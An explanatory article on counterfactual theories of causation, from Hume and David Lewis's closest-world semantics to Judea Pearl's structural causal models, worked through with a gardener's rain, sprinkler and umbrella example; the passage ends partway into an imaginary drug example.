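# Counterfactual reasoning as a test for causation, and how causal inference formalises it

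## What does the question "Would the ground be dry if it had not rained?" test?

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If it had not rained, the ground would be dry" or "The patient would have recovered without the drug." People use counterfactuals to look for causes. Philosophers have tried to define causation with them, and courts use them to decide liability. Causal inference, a mathematical discipline developed by statisticians, epidemiologists and economists, uses them to estimate from data how much difference one thing makes to another.

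The simplest use of a counterfactual is the but-for test, under which X counts as a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty* (2020), a job discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have many but-for causes. If one driver ran a red light and the other also made a mistake, both may be but-for causes of the crash. The ground is wet both because it rained and because nobody covered it with a tarpaulin. In everyday talk, people pick one such cause and call it "the" cause. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Causation* (1973), called the habits behind that choice "principles of invidious discrimination" and set them aside, because we need to know what makes something a cause at all before we can rank causes.

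A small weather record shows why people ask what would have happened even when they can look up what did happen.

### A record of 100 days

Suppose a gardener keeps notes for 100 days. It rains on 30 of them, and the ground is wet on all 30. The ground is also wet on 28 of the 70 days without rain, because a sprinkler ran. The neighbours carry umbrellas on the rainy days and on no others.

| | Ground wet | Ground dry | Days |
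|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No rain | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Umbrellas | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No umbrellas | 28 | 42 | 70 |

The ground was wet on every rainy day and on 40% of the other days. This difference is an association, a statistical dependence between two variables, which people also loosely call a correlation. Umbrellas appeared on exactly the rainy days, so they have the same association with wet ground. Any statistic calculated from the rain data will be identical for umbrellas. A thousand more days of data would not distinguish the two if umbrellas and rain kept coinciding.

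The but-for test distinguishes the rain from the umbrellas. On a rainy day when nothing else would have wetted the ground, the ground would have been dry without the rain. Without the umbrellas, the neighbours would have got wet and the ground would still have been wet. The umbrellas fail the test on all 30 days. The rain may not pass on all of them, because the sprinkler might have come on some days if it had not rained. Calculating how often requires a model of the sprinkler.

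The test can tell rain from umbrellas only if it excludes a kind of reasoning that runs from an effect back to its cause and then forward to something else. For example, one might reason that if nobody had been carrying an umbrella, that would have been because it wasn't raining, and so the ground would have been dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls this backtracking. Lewis ruled it out by holding the past as it was until about the moment of the supposed change, so the same rain falls and wets the ground even if nobody carries an umbrella.

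The difference between association and causation matters to anyone deciding how to act. Someone who sees umbrellas through a window can safely bet that the ground is wet, but confiscating the umbrellas won't keep the lawn dry. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins give a medical example in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Suppose aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years, but doctors mostly prescribe it to people at high risk of a cardiovascular death, so patients on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as patients who are not. A physician who sees only the second figure will withhold a drug that saves lives.

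### Where associations come from

If X and Y vary together, X may cause Y. Hernán and Robins list the other possible explanations: Y may cause X, X and Y may share a cause, the observer may have selected cases based on something that X and Y both affect, or the association may be due to chance.

Two things can be associated by chance. In all 17 US presidential elections from 1936 to 2000, the result of the Washington football team's last home game before the vote matched the election's outcome. The chance of guessing 17 fair coin flips in a row is about 1 in 131,000. But there are many teams and many statistics about each of them, and people forget the patterns that failed. The Washington pattern stopped holding in 2004. Chance associations shrink as the number of cases grows, so collecting more data helps to rule them out.

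An association between two things does not show which one causes the other. In the gardener's notes, it rained on 30 of the 58 days with wet ground and on none of the 42 days with dry ground, so wet ground predicts rain quite well, though it obviously does not cause it. The direction is not always so obvious. Medieval Europeans believed that lice were good for the health, because sick people seldom had any. In fact, lice are sensitive to body heat and leave a person who has a fever. They left before anyone noticed the other symptoms, so the loss of lice seemed to come before the illness. Even when the order of events is certain, it only rules out the later event as a cause of the earlier one, and does not show that the earlier event caused the later.

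Umbrellas and wet ground occur together because rain causes both. A factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so makes them vary together, is called a confounder. In an example from Hernán and Robins, people who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often because smokers carry lighters. An investigator who suspects this can look only at nonsmokers, among whom carrying a lighter no longer helps to predict cancer. The gardener can't do the same with umbrellas, because the notes record them on every rainy day and on no others. Comparing days with the same weather therefore can't show whether umbrellas make a difference. Someone would have to create a day that breaks the pattern, for example by persuading everyone on the street to leave their umbrellas at home in a downpour.

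The early statistician Karl Pearson called associations of this sort "spurious", and Udny Yule called them "fictitious" and "illusory". Hernán and Robins object that there is nothing fictitious about them, and they seem right, because umbrellas do go with wet ground. The mistake is to read the link as an effect of umbrellas. In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made shared causes into a principle, which Hofer-Szabó quotes in *The Common Cause Principle*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a ..." In Reichenbach's example, both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, and one looks for a blown fuse because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out together. The principle is good advice on where to look, but the "must" is harder to defend. The football streak was improbable too and presumably had no common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's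 Common Cause Principle* notes that philosophers have proposed a number of counterexamples and that quantum mechanics appears to violate assumptions the principle captures.

Selection is the least intuitive source of misleading associations. Suppose the gardener makes a note only when the ground is wet. The notes then cover 58 days, and the sprinkler ran on all 28 of those without rain, so it seems to come on whenever it doesn't rain. In the full notes, the sprinkler stayed off on 42 of the 70 rainless days. The gardener left those days out because the ground was dry. Hernán and Robins give a medical example, in which a gene variant raises the risk of heart disease but doesn't affect whether people smoke. The variant and smoking are unrelated in the whole population, but heart patients without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because their illness must have another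 cause, such as smoking. A researcher who recruits only from a heart clinic could conclude that the variant discourages smoking.

All of these can operate at once, alongside a genuine effect. A strong association between two variables is therefore not enough to show what produced it.

### What the word "cause" means

The idea that a cause is something the effect depends on in this way goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects "similar to the first, are followed by objects similar to the second". He then restated this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

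The regularity definition concerns what always follows what, while the counterfactual definition is the but-for test, and something can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the neighbours take their umbrellas out just before the first drops fall. Wet ground then follows on every umbrella day in the record, so umbrellas fit the regularity definition, but the ground would have been wet without them. A dropped cigarette that starts a fire in dry grass meets only the counterfactual definition, since there would have been no fire without it but most dropped cigarettes start nothing.

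(Hume gives a further definition straight afterwards, which he himself calls "another definition": a cause is an object whose appearance "always conveys the thought to that other". Umbrellas meet this one too. Some philosophers mean this psychological definition when they speak of Hume's second, while Lewis means the counterfactual one.)

Defenders of regularity can account for the cigarette. In the version of their theory current when Lewis wrote, a cause is roughly any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws of nature, are together sufficient for the effect. The cigarette belongs to such a set, along with the dry grass and the oxygen. The umbrellas are still a problem, because if people in this street carry umbrellas only in the rain, and rain always wets the ground, then umbrellas plus the circumstances are sufficient for wet ground. Lewis objected that theories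 like this confuse an event's causes with other effects of those causes, and with effects of the event itself. He admitted he had no proof that the theories were beyond repair, but he thought "the prospects look dark" and proposed to build on Hume's "other words" instead.

The two definitions also differ in that a regularity concerns kinds of thing, such as rainy days and wet ground in general, while the but-for test, as Hume words it, concerns particular objects. Philosophers accordingly distinguish singular causal claims ("this rain wet the ground") from general ones ("smoking causes cancer"). A general claim can hold even if a particular smoker would have fallen ill anyway. Lewis points out that a sentence of the form "C-events cause E-events" has at least three readings, and the gardener's notes support different verdicts on them. If "rain causes wet ground" means that some rain has wetted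 some ground, it is true. If it means that every case of wet ground had rain as a cause, the 28 sprinkler days are counterexamples. If it means that every fall of rain wets some ground, it fits the 30 rainy days, though on some of them a running sprinkler might have wetted the ground instead.

For some decades philosophers used counterfactuals to analyse singular causal claims and probabilities to analyse general ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that division no longer holds, and a single framework based on equations now dominates the discussion of both.

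### Meaning and evidence

What a causal claim means is a separate question from how anyone could find out whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* describes how Hume first asked what the necessary connection between cause and effect is, then asked how anyone knows about it, and used his answer to the second question to settle the first. On his account, experience shows one thing following another but never one thing making another happen, so, as far as anyone can tell, there are only regularities.

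A claim can be clear even when nobody can check it. Hernán and Robins describe a patient, Zeus, who receives a heart transplant on January 1 and dies five days later. Suppose someone knows, "perhaps by divine revelation", that he would have been alive on that fifth day without the operation. Then the transplant killed him. Another patient, Hera, has the same operation and survives, and would have survived without it too, so it had no effect on whether she lived those five days. Both verdicts are easy to understand, but without revelation nobody can check them, because each patient either has the operation or doesn't, and we can observe only the outcome that follows.

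The gardener is in the same position, with no entry for any of the 30 rainy days as it would have been without rain. The 70 other days are the closest substitute, and whether they are a fair one depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as what switches the sprinkler on. *Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of a primer on causal inference, describes a drug that looks harmful overall. Women take it more often than men and, because of an effect of estrogen, are also less likely to recover, with or without it. Whether the drug helps or harms is "nowhere to be found in simple statistics", and a doctor needs to know how the figures came about.

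Philosophers in Hume's tradition mostly ignored his counterfactual definition of causation for two centuries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the obscurity of counterfactuals. Unlike a regularity, which consists of events that happened, a counterfactual can describe something that never did, such as a dry version of a Tuesday when it rained. Until the early 1970s, nobody had a well-developed account of what could make such a statement true.

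## What makes a statement about what would have happened true?

No records can show the gardener what a rainy day would have been like without the rain. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker raised this difficulty in *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968). An investigator can gather evidence only in the actual world, so where are the facts that make a counterfactual true?

The laws of nature alone don't guarantee that a match would light if someone struck it, because the match also has to be dry and there has to be oxygen. So we have to add some facts about the situation to the laws. We can't add all of them, since they include the facts that nobody struck the match and that it didn't light. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which facts we may keep. His answer, as Collins, Hall and Paul recount in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, was those that are "cotenable" with the supposition. A fact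 is cotenable with striking the match if it would still hold if someone struck the match. That is another counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

The gardener has the same problem. Everyone would imagine a rainy afternoon without the rain as one with the tarpaulin still in the shed and the puddles gone, but it is harder to say why.

### The closest worlds

Stalnaker began with Frank Ramsey's suggestion for deciding whether to believe an "if" statement. You add the "if" part to your beliefs, change the others only as much as consistency requires, and see whether you now believe the "then" part. To define when such a statement is true, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. "If A, then B" is true if B is true in a world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world.

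In 1973, Lewis proposed a rule similar to Stalnaker's. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Stalnaker's rule selects a single world, so either "if A were true, C would be true" or its opposite, "if A were true, C would be false", must be true. Lewis allows worlds to be equally close, so both can be false. He also believed that other possible worlds are as real as this one, but most philosophers who use the framework do not rely on that belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

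The rule explains why "If it had not rained, the ground would be dry" can be true together with "If it had not rained and the sprinkler had run, the ground would be wet." Collins and colleagues compare this to towns. The closest town with a bank may have no hardware store, but the closest town with both a bank and a restaurant may have one.

The rule also avoids Goodman's circle, provided someone can say what makes a world close without using counterfactuals. Closeness is vague, so it is unclear whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had commanded in Korea. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) allows either answer, depending on the conversation. Lewis accepted that causation inherits some of this vagueness.

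With counterfactuals in hand, Lewis could define causal dependence. An event e depends causally on a distinct event c if e would occur if c did, and would not occur if c did not. When both events actually happened, the first half is automatically true, because no world is closer to the actual world than itself. What remains is the but-for test. (Lewis counted c as a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, and later replaced dependence with a broader notion of influence.)

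The word "distinct" excludes connections that aren't causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples. Nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", because one event is part of the other, and nobody can say "Hello" loudly without saying it, because one event implies the other. Similarly, this afternoon's shower could not have happened without its first ten minutes, but those minutes didn't cause the shower, because they are part of it.

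### Why the umbrellas don't cause the wet ground

"If nobody had carried umbrellas, it would not have rained" sounds odd, but "If nobody had carried umbrellas, it would have to have been a dry day" sounds much better. Lewis noticed that "would have to have been" is typical of backtracking, which is reasoning from an effect to its cause. In an example he borrowed, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis thought that counterfactuals are vague, that each conclusion is true on some way of resolving the vagueness, and that we ordinarily resolve it so that Jack would refuse.

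A counterfactual definition of causation needs the ordinary way. Suppose that on a day when the sprinkler is off, rain begins at 3:00, the neighbours open their umbrellas at 3:01, and the ground is wet by 3:10. Someone who backtracks can argue as follows:

1. Without umbrellas at 3:01, there would have been no rain at 3:00.
2. Without umbrellas or rain, the ground would have been dry at 3:10.
3. So without umbrellas at 3:01, the ground would have been dry at 3:10.

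The umbrellas now pass the but-for test. The same argument would apply whenever a shared cause reliably produces two effects, so a falling barometer would count as a cause of the storm that follows it.

Lewis denies the first step. On his account, to find out what would have happened without umbrellas, we keep everything as it was until just before 3:01, when the rain is already falling, then change only what the neighbours do and let events run on. The rain continues and the ground is wet at 3:10, so the wet ground does not depend on the umbrellas. To find out what would have happened without rain, we keep everything as it was until just before 3:00 and remove the rain. The neighbours see a dry street and leave their umbrellas closed, and the ground stays dry. The umbrellas and the wet ground both depend on the rain, and neither depends on the other.

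A seemingly simpler rule, that causes come before their effects, would stop the wet ground from counting as a cause of the rain. But the umbrellas open nine minutes before the ground is wet, so the rule wouldn't stop them from counting as a cause of the wet ground. Lewis also disliked ruling out backward causation, as in stories of time travel, by definition.

### Small miracles

Lewis still had to show that a world with the same past is the closest. Ordinary judgements of similarity don't give that result. The philosopher Kit Fine objected that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust, yet a world where he presses it and the signal fails looks far more like ours than one where the holocaust happens.

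Lewis replied by comparing several worlds in which Nixon presses a button that works perfectly. He assumed that the laws are deterministic, so that two worlds that obey them are exactly alike either at all times or at none. A world where Nixon presses the button must therefore either differ from ours throughout its past or break one of our laws somewhere, which Lewis called a miracle.

| What happens | Miracles | Exact match with actual history |
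|---|---|---|
| A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, and the missiles launch | One tiny one | Until just before he presses it |
| Nixon presses the button and no law is broken | None | Never |
| Nixon presses the button, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two tiny ones | Until just before he presses it |
| Nixon presses the button, and then the signal and every trace of his act vanish | One tiny and one enormous | Before he presses it, and again soon after |

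Most people think that the first row describes what would have happened. For that world to be closest, Lewis needed these priorities, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied miracles.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local miracles.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

The world with the perfect cover-up ranks lower on the first priority, the world in which no law is broken on the second, and the world with the failed signal on the third.

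Collins and colleagues call this "reverse engineering", because Lewis worked back from counterfactuals he already accepted. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that those counterfactuals are true. It is still useful because it mentions laws and matching facts but not causes, so it could be part of a definition of causation. If the neighbours had left their umbrellas at home, it seems that the laws of nature would have held and the early universe would have been the same. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that under deterministic laws the standard theories, including Lewis's, must reject one of those two claims.

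The ranking also makes no reference to past or future. Lewis explained the difference between them by the fact that events in our world leave a great many traces. If Nixon pressed the button, he would leave a fingerprint, a memory, a click on a tape, a slightly warm wire, and light travelling out of the window. A change in a few neurons is enough to make history diverge from its actual course, but for history to rejoin that course, a miracle would have to remove every trace. Worlds that keep the actual past are therefore closer to ours than worlds that keep the actual future, so effects depend on causes and not the reverse. Lewis thought this might not hold in every world, since in one containing a single atom, rejoining would be as easy as diverging.

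### Gretta's egg

Elga (2000) showed in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that rejoining can be easy in our world too. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. One small miracle at 8:05 could give a world that matches ours from then on, but in which Gretta never cracked the egg.

Newtonian mechanics lets us run the laws backwards from the state of the world at 8:05. The egg uncooks. Vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it. This requires vast numbers of molecules to move in extremely precise coordination. If we move a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 before running the laws backwards, they knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the waves never form. The egg stays in the pan, and further back in time it cools and eventually rots.

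In this history, seen forwards, a puddle of rotten slime forms in a pan, slowly becomes fresh, warms up, and by 8:05 is exactly like an egg that has just been fried. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing it, but she never did. This is wildly improbable, but it breaks no law except in the displacement of the molecules.

So the traces of an event don't guarantee that it happened, even given the laws, and Lewis was wrong to think that a miracle has to deal with each of them separately. He wanted the closest world to be one with a small miracle and a perfectly matching past. Elga's world has a small miracle and a perfectly matching future, and nothing in Lewis's ranking puts it further away. Because neither world is closer, Lewis's rule no longer makes it true that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, she would not have eaten it. Elga argues that milk mixing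 into coffee, shattering glass and popping balloons are sensitive in the same way.

One reply, suggested by Collins and colleagues, is that the ranking could give weight to a world's overall pattern of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Entropy increases when eggs break and coffee cools, but it falls over much of the past of Elga's world, so this ranking would put that world further away. Lewis had ended his paper by regretting that he didn't know how to connect his asymmetries with entropy.

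Collins and colleagues also suggest leaving the asymmetry unexplained and simply requiring causes to precede their effects. To find out what would have happened without a cause, we take the complete state of the world when the cause occurred, change it locally just enough to remove the cause, and use the laws to work out what follows. This works for the egg and rain examples. Lewis had rejected a similar method because it makes the asymmetry true by definition and handles only suppositions about particular times, which excludes "If kangaroos had no tails". Collins and colleagues think that someone who only wants to analyse causation can accept those limits, partly because Lewis's own ranking also has trouble with time travel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other philosophers have tried to derive the asymmetry from statistical mechanics or from the point of view of agents.

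Elga's objection doesn't show that we should stop holding the past fixed. It undermines Lewis's explanation of why we do.

### Which comes first, counterfactuals or causation?

The philosopher James Woodward avoids the ranking by asking what would happen if someone intervened. On his account, as Hoerl, McCormack and Beck describe it in *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, A causes B if a stable relationship between them holds under a range of interventions on A. An intervention must change A without affecting B by any other route. Persuading the neighbours to leave their umbrellas at home in a downpour could count as an intervention on umbrellas. Stopping the rain would also get rid of the umbrellas, but it doesn't count because it would dry the ground whatever the neighbours did. Intervening by persuasion prevents backtracking, because the umbrellas' absence then gives no reason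 to think the rain has stopped.

This definition of an intervention uses the notion of causing twice, because an intervention must cause A and must not affect B by another route. Woodward therefore accepts that his account can't reduce causation to something else. He denies that it is viciously circular, because we can check whether something is an intervention on umbrellas without already knowing whether umbrellas wet the ground.

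Lewis hoped to define causation in terms of counterfactuals, and to explain counterfactuals in terms of laws and matching facts across possible worlds. In *Causation first*, Edgington (2011) argues that he had the order backwards. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. "If I had bet on heads, I would have won" seems true, as long as your bet would not have affected the toss. If a swindler tossing the coin can influence how it lands, the claim is doubtful. So whether we hold the result of the toss fixed depends on whether the bet would have affected it, which is a causal question.

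The case is difficult for Lewis because the toss comes after the bet, so keeping the past fixed doesn't settle how the coin lands. If the coin is genuinely random, it could land either way without a miracle. Only approximate similarity favours heads, and Lewis gave that little or no weight. He knew of a case of this kind from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, and wrote that he "would like to know why" such conflicting cases come out differently. According to *Morgenbesser's Coin* (Loewenstein 2021), it is widely believed that any plausible theory must appeal to causal independence to get the coin right, which threatens attempts to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals.

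Edgington also attacks Lewis's treatment of measuring instruments. Lewis said that if a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been faulty. That makes whether the barometer works depend on what it reads, which is also backwards. She argues that causation is more basic in our experience, because we see someone drink the milk or cut the bread but never see what would have happened otherwise. That seems right about many everyday cases, though it doesn't help with a drug whose effect nobody can see. The coin example is the stronger argument, because it is hard to say why the result of the toss should stay fixed without mentioning that the bet doesn't affect it.

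If Edgington is right, the counterfactual analysis can't reduce causal facts to facts about what happens and the laws that govern it, or explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. The but-for test could still be accurate, but applying it would require causal judgements that the test doesn't supply.

This may not bother working scientists, who rarely start with no causal knowledge. A researcher who assigns a drug by coin flip assumes that the flip itself doesn't cure anyone, which is a causal assumption, but not one about the drug. Similarly, a gardener who persuades the neighbours to leave their umbrellas at home must assume that persuading them does nothing to the lawn. If the gardener also covers the lawn with a tarpaulin that afternoon, it will stay dry, and umbrellas will seem to make it wet.

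## How does a structural causal model compute what would have happened?

A structural causal model represents causal assumptions as equations, which makes them easier to check. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these models in the 1990s from earlier work in genetics and economics. Each equation describes how one variable gets its value. To find out what would have happened, we change one equation and solve the others again, without having to rank possible worlds.

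### The equations

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model as a combination of four things:

- a set U of background variables, which factors outside the model determine
- a set V of modelled variables
- a set F of functions, one for each modelled variable, which give its value from the values of some of the other variables
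- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables

To model the lawn, suppose a faulty timer switches the sprinkler on at random on 40% of days, whatever the weather. There are four modelled variables, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it doesn't. There are two background variables, *weather* and *timer*. The functions are:

- rain ← weather
- sprinkler ← timer
- wet ground ← 1 if rain = 1 or sprinkler = 1, and 0 otherwise
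- umbrellas ← rain

*Weather* stands for whatever in the atmosphere makes it rain, and equals 1 with probability 0.3. *Timer* stands for whatever happens inside the timer, and equals 1 with probability 0.4, independently of the weather. All the chance in the model is in these two variables. Their values fix everything else, so there are only four kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Probability | Ground | Umbrellas |
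|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Wet | Yes |
| Rain only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Wet | Yes |
| Sprinkler only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Wet | No |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | Dry | No |

The ground is wet with probability 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.58. Over 100 days, the model predicts exactly the figures in the gardener's notes. The notes don't record whether the sprinkler ran on the rainy days. The model predicts that it ran on 12 of them, but only because we assumed that the timer doesn't depend on the weather.

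Every such model has a graph, with an arrow to each variable from the modelled variables in its equation. Here, the arrows go from rain to umbrellas, from rain to wet ground and from sprinkler to wet ground. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that the arrows never form a loop, so that we can work out the values in order, causes before effects.

Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the assumptions lie in the arrows we leave out. Drawing an arrow only allows for an effect, whose size we may learn from the data, but leaving one out assumes there is no effect. By drawing no arrow from umbrellas to wet ground, we assumed that umbrellas don't wet the ground. We also assumed that nothing in the background affects both the rain and the sprinkler. Someone who doubted that would add a dashed, double-headed arrow between them.

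Algebra alone can't express causal claims, because an algebraic equation can be read in either direction. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, we can write y = βx + u, where β is the strength of the effect and u covers everything else that affects the symptom. But we can rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which looks as though the symptom causes the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this problem by adding a diagram with arrows to the equations. The sign ← has the same purpose. Writing y ← βx + u means that y takes the value on the right, and the expression can't be reversed. According to *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019), only a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

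We also assume that each equation would still hold if another one changed. If the neighbours threw away their umbrellas, rain would wet the ground as before. This assumption makes a model easy to revise, because we can change one part and leave the rest as it was. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) describes a pavement that rain or a sprinkler can wet, where the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, we delete the arrows into and out of it. If someone puts a tent over the pavement, we delete the arrow from rain to wet pavement.

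### Changing one equation

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x from outside. In the model, the intervention replaces X's equation with X ← x and leaves the other equations and the probabilities of the background variables unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea to economists of the 1940s, and say that Strotz and Wold called it "wiping out" an equation in 1960. Pearl credits a lecture that Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991, which included a slide showing how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable.

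With the model, we can distinguish what we learn from seeing umbrellas from what would happen if we made people carry them, which we couldn't do with the gardener's notes. If we see umbrellas, we know that it has rained, so the ground is wet with probability 1. If we see none, the probability is 0.28/0.70 = 0.4. Suppose instead that we make everyone in the street carry an umbrella, whatever the weather. We replace "umbrellas ← rain" with "umbrellas ← 1". The equation for the ground doesn't include umbrellas, so the ground is still wet with probability 0.58. The probability is the same if we ban umbrellas.

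Preventing rain does raise the probability that the ground is dry, from 0.42 to 0.6, because with "rain ← 0" the ground is wet only if the sprinkler runs. An intervention stops a variable from depending on its causes but leaves the equations for its effects unchanged, so the umbrella equation still copies the rain and the neighbours leave their umbrellas at home.

### Would it be dry if it had not rained?

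The probability of 0.6 applies to a day we know nothing about. People usually ask what would have happened when they already know something about what did happen. Suppose the gardener comes home after dark and finds the ground wet, without knowing why. Would the ground be dry if it had not rained?

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives a procedure with three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

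1. Use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Intervene, by replacing the equation of the variable that we are supposing to be different.
3. Recompute the outcome from the new equations and the updated background.

In the lawn example, we observe that the ground is wet. This rules out the days with neither rain nor sprinkler, so we divide the other probabilities by 0.58 to make them add up to 1. Then we set "rain ← 0" and work out whether the ground would be wet on each remaining kind of day.

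| Kind of day | Probability before | Probability given wet ground | Ground without rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 0.12 | 0.21 | Wet |
| Rain only | 0.18 | 0.31 | Dry |
| Sprinkler only | 0.28 | 0.48 | Wet |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0 | Dry |

Without rain, the ground would have been dry only on the rain-only days. The answer is 0.18/0.58, or about 0.31.

This is about half of the 0.6 we got by preventing rain on an arbitrary day. In both calculations, the ground ends up dry exactly when the sprinkler is off. But wet ground is evidence that the sprinkler ran, raising that probability from 0.4 to 0.40/0.58, or about 0.69, and leaving 0.31 for the sprinkler being off. The 0.6 includes the 42 days in 100 on which the ground would have been dry even without preventing rain, and the gardener can rule those out because the ground is wet.

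If the gardener then learns from a neighbour that it did rain, the answer goes back up to 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. The rain is enough to account for the wet ground, so the wet ground is no longer evidence about the sprinkler. So if the timer ignores the weather, the rain passes the but-for test on about 18 of the 30 rainy days in the gardener's notes. On the other 12, the sprinkler would have wetted the ground without the rain, though it seems odd to say the rain had no part in wetting the ground on those days.

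All three steps matter. If we skip the update, the probability of dry ground comes out at 0.6, which is too high. If we skip the intervention and just add "it did not rain" to what we know, it comes out at 0, which is too low, because the ground is wet and the sprinkler must therefore have run. Pearl illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but not "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." To judge the first, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed. To judge the second, we leave that open and work out what would have happened without Oswald's shot. In our example, given wet ground, "If it didn't rain, the sprinkler ran" is certain, but "If it hadn't rained, the sprinkler would have run" has a probability of only 0.69.

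### What the equations do for Lewis's problems

Pearl presents the procedure as a concrete version of Ramsey's suggestion about "if" statements. It uses "mini-surgeries" on equations where Lewis uses small miracles. Suppose we see umbrellas and ask what would have happened without them. We infer from the umbrellas that *weather* is 1 (rain). We then replace the umbrellas' equation with "umbrellas ← 0". The rain falls as before, and the ground is wet. The backtracking argument, from no umbrellas to no rain, fails because the umbrellas no longer depend on the weather in the modified model.

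Fine's objection about President Nixon also loses its force. To suppose that Nixon pressed the button, we change only the equation for pressing the button and keep the equation for the wire, so the signal gets through.

The procedure also gives the right answer for Edgington's coin. If the equation for the toss doesn't include the bet, the coin still lands heads when we change the bet. For the swindler's toss, the equation has to include the bet. But choosing the equation requires a causal judgement, so the procedure only works out what follows from causal claims we already accept, and doesn't answer Edgington's objection.

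### A single patch of soil

The model of the lawn has only yes-or-no variables. Suppose the gardener instead records rainfall in millimetres and measures how moist a patch of soil is, and that the equation is:

moisture ← 10 + 0.5 × rainfall + background

The background term covers everything else that makes a patch wetter or drier than usual, such as shade or clay, and averages zero over the garden. One day, after 20 millimetres of rain, a patch has a moisture of 23. How moist would it have been without the rain?

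An average patch with the same rainfall would have a moisture of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so this patch has a background term of 3. Setting rainfall to 0 and keeping the 3 gives 10 + 0 + 3 = 13. If we had ignored the measurement, we would have predicted the average moisture without rain, which is 10. But this patch is wetter than average for its rainfall, and it would have been wetter than average without rain too.

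For linear equations such as this, Pearl derives a shortcut in his 2009 overview, which is to take the actual outcome and add the coefficient times the change in the cause. Here that gives 23 + 0.5 × (0 − 20) = 13. The result has no probability attached, because only one value of the background term fits the measurements. In the wet-ground example, three kinds of day fitted the evidence, so we had to average over them.

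### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, which he links to seeing, doing and imagining. The calculations above include all three levels.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | We see umbrellas. How likely is the ground to be wet? | 1 |
| Intervention | We make everyone carry an umbrella. How likely is the ground to be wet? | 0.58 |
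| Intervention | We prevent rain. How likely is the ground to be dry? | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual | The ground is wet. How likely is it that it would be dry had it not rained? | 0.31 |

In symbols, an association is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. An intervention is P(y | do(x)). A typical counterfactual is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′. A counterfactual need not condition on the outcome. For example, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also classes "How would this treatment have worked for people who received a different one?" as a third-level question.

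A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. An intervention question is a counterfactual with no evidence to update on, and an association question involves no intervention. The reverse doesn't hold. A shop can't tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers might react differently from those who faced high prices in the past. Even an experiment can't show how the patients who took a drug would have done without it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost every model, answers at one level leave some questions at the next level open.

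They also describe an imaginary drug that looks very different at each of the three levels. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients, and no others, have high blood pressure, which doctors usually treat with the drug. Resistant patients who take it survive, and other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

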